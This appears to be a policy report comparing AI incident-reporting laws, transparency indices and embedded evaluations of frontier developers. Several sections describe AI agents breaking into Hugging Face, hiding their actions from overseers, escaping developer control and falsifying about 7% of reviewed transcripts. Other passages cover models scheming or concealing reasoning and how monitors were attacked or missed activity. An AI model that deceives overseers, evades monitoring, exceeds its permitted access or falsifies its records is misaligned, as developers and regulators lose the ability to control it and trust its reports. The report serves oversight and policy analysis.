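The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. This applies whatever the company's revenue. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

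These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides.

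The Act gives little detail on what companies must document, so the Commission had experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI has signed. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework, and a detailed report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. They must keep their documentation for ten years and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test each model.

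The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of these documents, not the full text, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europe therefore depends mainly on officials to read long reports, while the American states depend more on outsiders, who get short ones.

Under the Code, a company has two days to submit a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

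| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
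| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
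- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents' conduct matches part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in did no harm on that scale. The third category doesn't apply either, because nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

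The fourth comes closest to applying, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but that defence would be weak if the evaluation was meant to test whether the models could hack rather than whether they would deceive their overseers. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 does not specify how much higher the risk must be. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged the incident to be below the threshold.

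Legislators chose a narrow definition. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

The RAISE Act would have given the same result in New York had it been in force, because its four categories are the same. The act's original version would probably have covered the break-in. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that it required companies to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Illinois's law is based largely on California's and New York's, so it would probably have given the same result as those laws.

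The EU's wording is broader. The Code's five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, and the duty to report doesn't depend on an injury or a billion-dollar loss. An experimental model may not be covered, because the Act regulates models that a company places on the market. However, the Code requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including its development. OpenAI might have had an argument for not reporting, but it notified the EU anyway.

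A month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has pursued OpenAI by other means. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 and then served the company with a subpoena, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.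 No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Misleading the public about catastrophic risk would also violate SB 53, as would breaking a published framework. But the front page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition. Bonta has an obvious reason to use the older laws, because they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules leads only to a fine.

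The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial. If none of them injured anyone or came close to a catastrophe, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of them.

### GovAI's seven changes

On 18 September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a set of proposals titled *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

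Its first two recommendations would extend reporting laws to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 doesn't exclude internal incidents, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. But a model in testing rarely injures anyone directly, so a rule based on injury will miss most of what goes wrong in testing. If the law covered near misses, OpenAI would certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, and probably many of its other losses of control.

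A broad rule could also overwhelm the office that receives the reports. A model's failed attempt to run a forbidden command is arguably a near miss, and a large company might see this every day. Lawmakers could require a prompt report only when a model gets past a containment barrier, reaches an outside system or evades monitoring, and let companies report the rest as a quarterly total.

GovAI's next three recommendations would make incidents easier to investigate. The first would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which even the EU does not require. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was voluntary, and GovAI thinks it produced useful lessons but was too limited to answer some important questions. The second would require companies to make it easier to tell whose agent did something. A victim may see only a stream of requests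 from rented computers, and if nobody can trace the agent, its developer may never hear of the incident. The third would specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 makes them keep unredacted copies of published documents but doesn't mention logs of what a model did, which an investigator would need far more.

The sixth recommendation is to try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. American aviation has had a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. In the lawsuit against OpenAI, the state quoted the company's own count of its failures against it, which shows why a company might want such protection. The danger is that a reckless company could escape punishment by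 confessing promptly. A sensible compromise would bar the state from using the report as evidence but still let it penalise conduct that it can prove by other means.

Under the last recommendation, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would learn from it. This may be the most valuable of the seven for safety, because even a perfect report to a regulator about a broken sandbox doesn't stop a rival from using one with the same flaw.

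### What companies should report about internal use

Even under better incident rules, officials would learn about internal models only after something had gone wrong. SB 53's quarterly summaries are supposed to give earlier warning, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information companies should disclose about internal deployment. Under SB 53, a company summarises whatever assessment it has made. The Code requires a description of how a model has been used, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. Companies could therefore comply with anything from a page of reassurance to detailed figures.

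Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that would make the reports comparable. Besides the questions about autonomy and human review described earlier, they would ask how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. If that share rises quickly, the company may be handing over more of its research to AI. They would also ask which uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

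The researchers also want scores on public tests of software engineering and AI research, updated with every major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. That would fit California's quarterly schedule. They acknowledge that the best models may be close to the top of these tests, in which case the scores would be a poor measure of further progress. Figures on autonomy and human review will probably stay useful for longer, because they measure how much a company relies on a model and do not depend on a test's difficulty.

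Charnock and colleagues would keep some details confidential, including how much of its computing a company uses for internal research, because publicly announcing a large shift to such research might push rivals to do the same. They would publish details of a model's origins after a short delay. California already has a confidential channel, so it mainly needs to decide what companies should send through it.

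### Two assessments of the state laws

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, looks at how California should carry out SB 53. It treats the law as an example of the "trust but verify" policy described earlier. Much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework, and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

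Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to develop more capacity for independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The Hugging Face case supports their point about incidents. It also suggests that good implementation can only do so much, because officials can sort only the reports the law requires companies to send.

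The group had close ties to the people it was writing about, which have since become closer. One writer now works at the emergency office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The group's ties gave the report practical expertise, but people with such careers may find it natural to improve a system that leaves most decisions with the companies.

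The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", mainly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He also credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

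Bailey is right about the pace of change. If a legislature had written a list of required tests into law in 2024, companies would now be running some that no longer measured anything useful. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an outdated safeguard and has 30 days to publish and justify the change. The law's definition of an incident, however, is fixed and prescriptive, and it failed to cover the first major break-in by a developer's own agents. Bailey's argument is therefore also a reason to let an agency update the definition as the technology changes, within limits set by the legislature.

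### Federal law

No federal law fills these gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty on American AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Laws written for other purposes cover some cases:

- A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
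- Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may fall outside all three. The first two depend on harm to investors or on exposed data. The third punishes deception, so a company that has said nothing misleading may be able to stay silent.

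Congress has been considering a bill that would require companies to report attempts by AI to evade human oversight, and another that would let the Commerce Department demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable care. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The president warned states against it in December 2025, but six months later they were increasingly doing it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* still finds signs of agreement, since bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would require developers to publish safety frameworks, as the three state laws do.

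On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed that California go well beyond disclosure, with minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement and an emergency power to shut AI systems down, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, could block some of these measures. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

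SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept compliance with federal incident rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules are at least as strict. The danger is that a weaker federal law could override state law and let companies stop sending reports that California has only just begun to receive.

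## What companies disclose, and whether disclosure changes conduct

The disclosure laws are so recent that most evidence on what AI companies reveal comes from what they published voluntarily. The most detailed record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced three times since 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, including some that few people would call frontier developers, such as IBM and Midjourney.

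### How the index works

The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies after release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to submit answers. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from documents the companies had published, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

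Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected information on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. That is a large change when the final average is 41, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into dealing with the researchers.

The first indicator covers how a developer acquires the data it uses to build its model. The scoring rule lists six methods, including crawling the web, licensing data and generating it with other models, and allows others. OpenAI answered with a passage from a system card that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, gives this answer zero because it leaves the exact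 methods unclear. A reader can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI used other models to generate data. CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for naming four methods: public datasets, web crawling, licensing and synthetic data.

A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not the facts reflect well on it. It can even earn the point about the pay and conditions of the people who produce its data by admitting that it doesn't know what they are.

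Some critics thought the first edition was too generous. The research group EleutherAI complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 got half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" although OpenAI had disclosed only trivial details of how it made the model. The 2025 rules are stricter. A company used to get a point for describing in general terms what its model could do, but to earn it now, the company must list the capabilities it optimised the model for.

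### What companies hide

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place at 14. (Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the results.)

The totals hide large differences between subjects. These are the shares of indicators that companies satisfied on seven of them:

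| Subject | Average of 13 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Usage data | 25% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| Computing power | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 8% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards for the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
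| Monitoring after release | 43% | 71% | 57% | 43% | 100% |

OpenAI and Anthropic reveal almost nothing about their training data or computing power, but they are more open than most companies about risks and safeguards. Their total scores obscure this because every indicator counts equally. A company gets one point for reporting how much water it used in training, the same as for stating what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. The scores for risks and safeguards are therefore a better guide than the total to whether a frontier developer warns the public of danger.

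The information is limited even on those subjects. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released what outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, even though a model may do well on a question simply because the answer was in its training data.

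This is roughly what the economics of voluntary disclosure would predict. Companies can sell more by publishing good test results, but publishing a risk may help someone sue them. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and ask about them. But four is a small sample, and one of those companies, Amazon, scored only 39.

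Some companies now explain why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, such as that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is misleading

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest result. Transparency has declined somewhat, but much less than the 17-point drop in the score suggests.

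Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged.

The set of companies in the index also changed. Nine appear in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. Most of the remaining difference between the two editions' overall averages comes from the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22. The five companies that left the index had also scored above average.

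The third change was that fewer companies wrote their own reports. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted one, but the researchers had to write six of the 13 in 2025. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 and the others 25. A company can reveal unpublished facts in its own report, which explains part of the gap. The companies that didn't submit reports were also somewhat less open in general. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, such as whether a company had released a model's weights, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the rest.

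Mistral's score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's, after two of these changes occurred together. Mistral stopped writing its own report, and the researchers switched from one of its open-weight models to a closed one.

Individual answers are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

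The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues republished it in a journal in 2026 without new scores. The next edition could show whether developers disclose more about their training data now that EU law requires them to publish a summary of it.

### Harm after release

A second assessment, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), focuses on what happens once people use the models. It covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found, rated progress since 2025 on four practices, separately for the organisations leading on each practice and for the rest of the field.

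The leaders made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. They made moderate progress in researching the effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made moderate progress on research and feedback but limited progress on incidents. The summary rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as limited in one place and moderate in another. These ratings measure improvement, so an organisation could make significant progress and still disclose too little.

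Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Commercial incentives may explain some of this, because companies can advertise with figures on how many people use a product and for what, but not with a count of serious incidents.

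Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. California's confidential summaries of internal risks are an example. Officials may therefore become better informed while the public does not.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

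The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed the White House commitments only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. OpenAI had come seventh in the 2025 transparency index. It did far better here largely because the commitments focused on areas such as testing and security and did not cover details of training data or computing power.

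Companies gave the least evidence that they protect their model weights from theft. The average on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores it reports for individual companies.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and companies have good reason to be discreet about their security. Some of the points are also too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, although half of the 16 made no models that produce them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of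 child sexual exploitation.

The wording of the commitments made them hard to score. Companies promised "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, without defining what would count. Two researchers working independently agreed on only 75.6% of the scores.

Readers also can't tell from these scores whether the promises changed what companies did, because the researchers did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. They suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making each commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they changed anything as a result.

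### What companies publish when researchers ask

For disclosure to make AI safer, companies have to publish something useful, somebody has to act on it, and the companies have to change their behaviour. The transparency index provides good evidence only about what companies publish.

The clearest evidence comes from the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Six months after the first edition, researchers used the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that took part in both editions released something new. The researchers could count new disclosures because each report recorded whether an answer was new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for instance, marks the size of IBM's training data as already public.

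Some of this information was easy for the companies to give. Several earned points by stating that they had not used human labour to create training data. Other disclosures were more substantial, such as the amount of computing power and the hardware used for a company's main model. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. So polite pressure from researchers can get companies to reveal more, but most of the companies they contacted in 2025 did not agree to submit reports.

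IBM's rise from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025 is harder to explain, because the questions became stricter. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, transparency guided the models from the outset. Even if it did, that doesn't explain why the score rose so much between the two years. In 2025 the index's researchers supplied sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. The index therefore probably influenced what IBM wrote down, though perhaps not how it built the model.

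Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their model weights, which looks much better than the results for the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to new disclosures that the index prompted. But a company that describes its security measures for the first time has not necessarily improved them.

The example closest to a change in conduct involves a legal standard, the EU's Code of Practice. Google's latest safety framework covers the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, a risk also listed in the Code. Wan and colleagues see this as evidence that the Code affects what companies disclose. The Code would also have changed Google's conduct if it led Google to test for manipulation, but the published framework doesn't show whether it did.

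An index may also work indirectly, by helping people who put pressure on companies. Kogen, whom Wang and colleagues cite, studied an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies and found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. The study drew on internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups.

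### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Outside AI, researchers have tested more directly whether disclosure changes conduct. The best-known case began in 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Diners could see the grade just before deciding where to eat, so a restaurant with a B or a C had a reason to clean its kitchen.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after restaurants began posting hygiene grades, inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the improvement, so restaurants must have become cleaner. The study became a standard example of disclosure making people safer.

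The estimate of illness depended on a comparison with the rest of California:

effect = (change in Los Angeles) − (change elsewhere in California)

This removes the effect of anything statewide, such as a hot summer. It gives the right answer only if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as illness elsewhere.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged that assumption in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). (Ho also sits on the advisory board of the transparency index.) They expanded the hospital data and added records of legally reportable illnesses. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a month and an outbreak raises the figure to 125. When the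 outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20%, even if no one has graded the restaurants.

To check this explanation, Ho and his colleagues applied the same calculation to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit. Better data and methods did not support the finding that illness had fallen in Los Angeles.

The grades may still have had an effect too small to show up in the data. Inspection scores did rise, which could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors became more lenient once a restaurant could lose its A over a point or two.

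### From restaurants to AI developers

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles was a favorable test of disclosure. The grades were simple, officials had inspected the kitchens, and the people reading the grades were the ones who might fall ill. A system card is long and technical, the company that built the model writes it, and many of the people at risk will never read it. If researchers can't show that restaurant grades reduced illness, supporters of AI disclosure can't assume that publication makes the public safer.

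But diners could respond to a bad grade only by eating somewhere else. Much AI disclosure is for regulators, courts and evaluators, who may be able to do more. Evidence from other fields is also more encouraging. In the studies accepted in the California climate ruling, for example, mandatory reporting reduced greenhouse gas emissions. A company can measure and reduce its emissions, and outsiders can compare them from year to year. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer might be the number of times its staff lost control of a model, which would be much easier to compare than a description of its safety culture.

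The restaurant studies also show why researchers should measure harm separately from compliance. Inspection scores rose without a clear fall in illness. A transparency score is an even less direct measure of harm, because the researchers who award it don't observe companies' internal practices.

The mistake about the outbreak would be easy to repeat with AI, because companies and legislators tend to act just after something has gone badly wrong. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. If it has fewer serious incidents in 2027, the new monitoring and the publicity may be part of the reason, but the number may also have fallen because the summer of 2026 was unusually bad.

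It will be difficult to find a fair comparison for testing whether disclosure laws change conduct, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a law in one large state affects nearly all of them at once. Catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to show whether a law works. Researchers could instead count lesser failures, such as escapes from a test environment. But a law that requires companies to report these will increase the number that people know about, so it might appear to be failing in its first years even if it is working.

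Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report earlier incidents under the same definitions, to provide a baseline. They could also examine individual decisions. If a company restricted access to its model weights a month before it had to describe its security, dated internal records might show whether the upcoming disclosure was the reason. An outsider would have to see those records, because a company that wants to avoid stricter rules has an incentive to say that disclosure has already improved its conduct.

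## Whether outsiders can check what companies say

Until 2026, outsiders who wanted to check a frontier developer's safety claims could do little except test its models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups try early versions of its models before release, and other developers have similar arrangements. The testers usually reach the model over the internet, give it tasks and study its answers. Some have had more than 20 working days and others less than a week. They examined whether GPT-5 could deceive people, plan laboratory work or break into computers.

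Such tests can show what a model is capable of, but they reveal much less about how the company trained it, what employees use it for, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside the companies to find out, an arrangement called an embedded assessment.

### What a test from outside misses

In April 2024, a paper listed in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argued that auditors should look inside a model as well as at its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of a newer argument that auditors should also look inside the company.

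Problems can appear during training and then become hard to detect. A model that schemes (works towards one goal while appearing to follow another) may at first say so in its written reasoning and later stop writing it down. Someone who tests only the finished model could conclude there was never a problem. An evaluator with copies saved at different points in training would have a better chance of spotting the change. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%.

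Developers also make training mistakes that a final test is unlikely to reveal. Anthropic reported that a technical error led it to reward a model partly for the contents of its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. That could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to anyone checking it for signs of trouble.

When a company uses a model internally, the danger depends on the model's surroundings. The same model could be fairly harmless when it answers customers' questions and dangerous when it can edit the company's code and start training runs. An outside tester can't see what permissions employees have given the model or how quickly they respond to an alarm. If the company doesn't plan to release the model, there may be no outside test.

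A company's own figures can badly mislead outsiders even when they are accurate. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. That may well have been true, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders learned this only afterward.

A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators to test. Charnock and colleagues doubt this would work well, because the real systems change constantly and the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched them. Remote access also means sending credentials over the internet, where someone could steal them. A company that wants to protect its secrets may therefore be safer with evaluators in its offices, using its laptops.

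### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they start. The paper's recommendations would give evaluators more work and influence, and the people the researchers thank for comments include the chief executive of Apollo, an evaluator. But most of the proposals have precedents in banking, nuclear power or food inspection.

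The researchers would have evaluators start by examining how a company monitors its internal agents, the security controls that limit what those agents can reach, and how well its models are aligned. For monitoring, evaluators would ask how much activity the monitors cover, how often they miss something harmful, and whether an alarm reaches a person in time. Security controls are harder to assess because a company has good reason to guard the details, and the researchers know of no embedded assessment that has tested them. For alignment, they suggest asking staff whether today's methods will still work on the models the staff expect in three, six and twelve months.

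Evaluators can test systems directly, question employees and read internal records. Charnock and colleagues want them to do all three so that they can check one source against another. For instance, a policy may require someone to review every alarm, while the engineers know that a filter discards most of them first. But the presence of evaluators may make employees more guarded, or push sensitive conversations into channels that the evaluators can't see.

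An assessment of fixed length is easiest to plan but may end just as the evaluators find something. A company that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects good results. Unannounced visits avoid this but are awkward to arrange when each visitor needs security vetting and a supervised laptop. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the banking regulator keeps staff at banks with assets over $500 billion. The law gives these inspectors authority that evaluators at a frontier developer lack.

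The fifth question is what terms evaluators should work under. They should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should have to give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule could apply to AI evaluators. It would not cover people who move from a company to an evaluator, such as Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Charnock and colleagues would not exclude them, because too few other people have the expertise.

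The options for publication range from total silence to a detailed report, which the researchers recommend at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Some companies may want an exit clause that lets them block publication altogether. That would make them more willing to take part, but the public would then hear mostly from companies with good results.

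If a company ignores a serious concern, Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take it first to a named senior employee and then to the board or another oversight body. They would add a government agency later, because companies might not volunteer for an assessment that could end with a report to the authorities.

Volunteering for outside evaluation also carries a legal risk. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. A developer that invites evaluators may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Voluntary assessments will therefore tend to attract companies that expect to look good, unless public pressure or a law gets the others to take part.

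### The first two assessments

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. It sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for working on site.

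That quick repair is better evidence of changed conduct than a higher score in a transparency index, because the evaluator found a specific fault and the company corrected it. But one person could cover only part of the monitoring. METR's account also does not mention any test of whether people responded properly to alarms, or any formal procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix something.

At about the same time, METR studied more companies in less depth. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI. METR did not need their approval to publish the report.

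The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on site. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data.

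The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and the agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. The three investigators could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

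The investigators could describe how the agents behaved but were in a weaker position to judge OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had the right to redact almost anything non-public, but the investigators were able to state that, apart from exceptions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore assume that the report includes most of the evidence its conclusions depend on.

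### METR's later work at Anthropic

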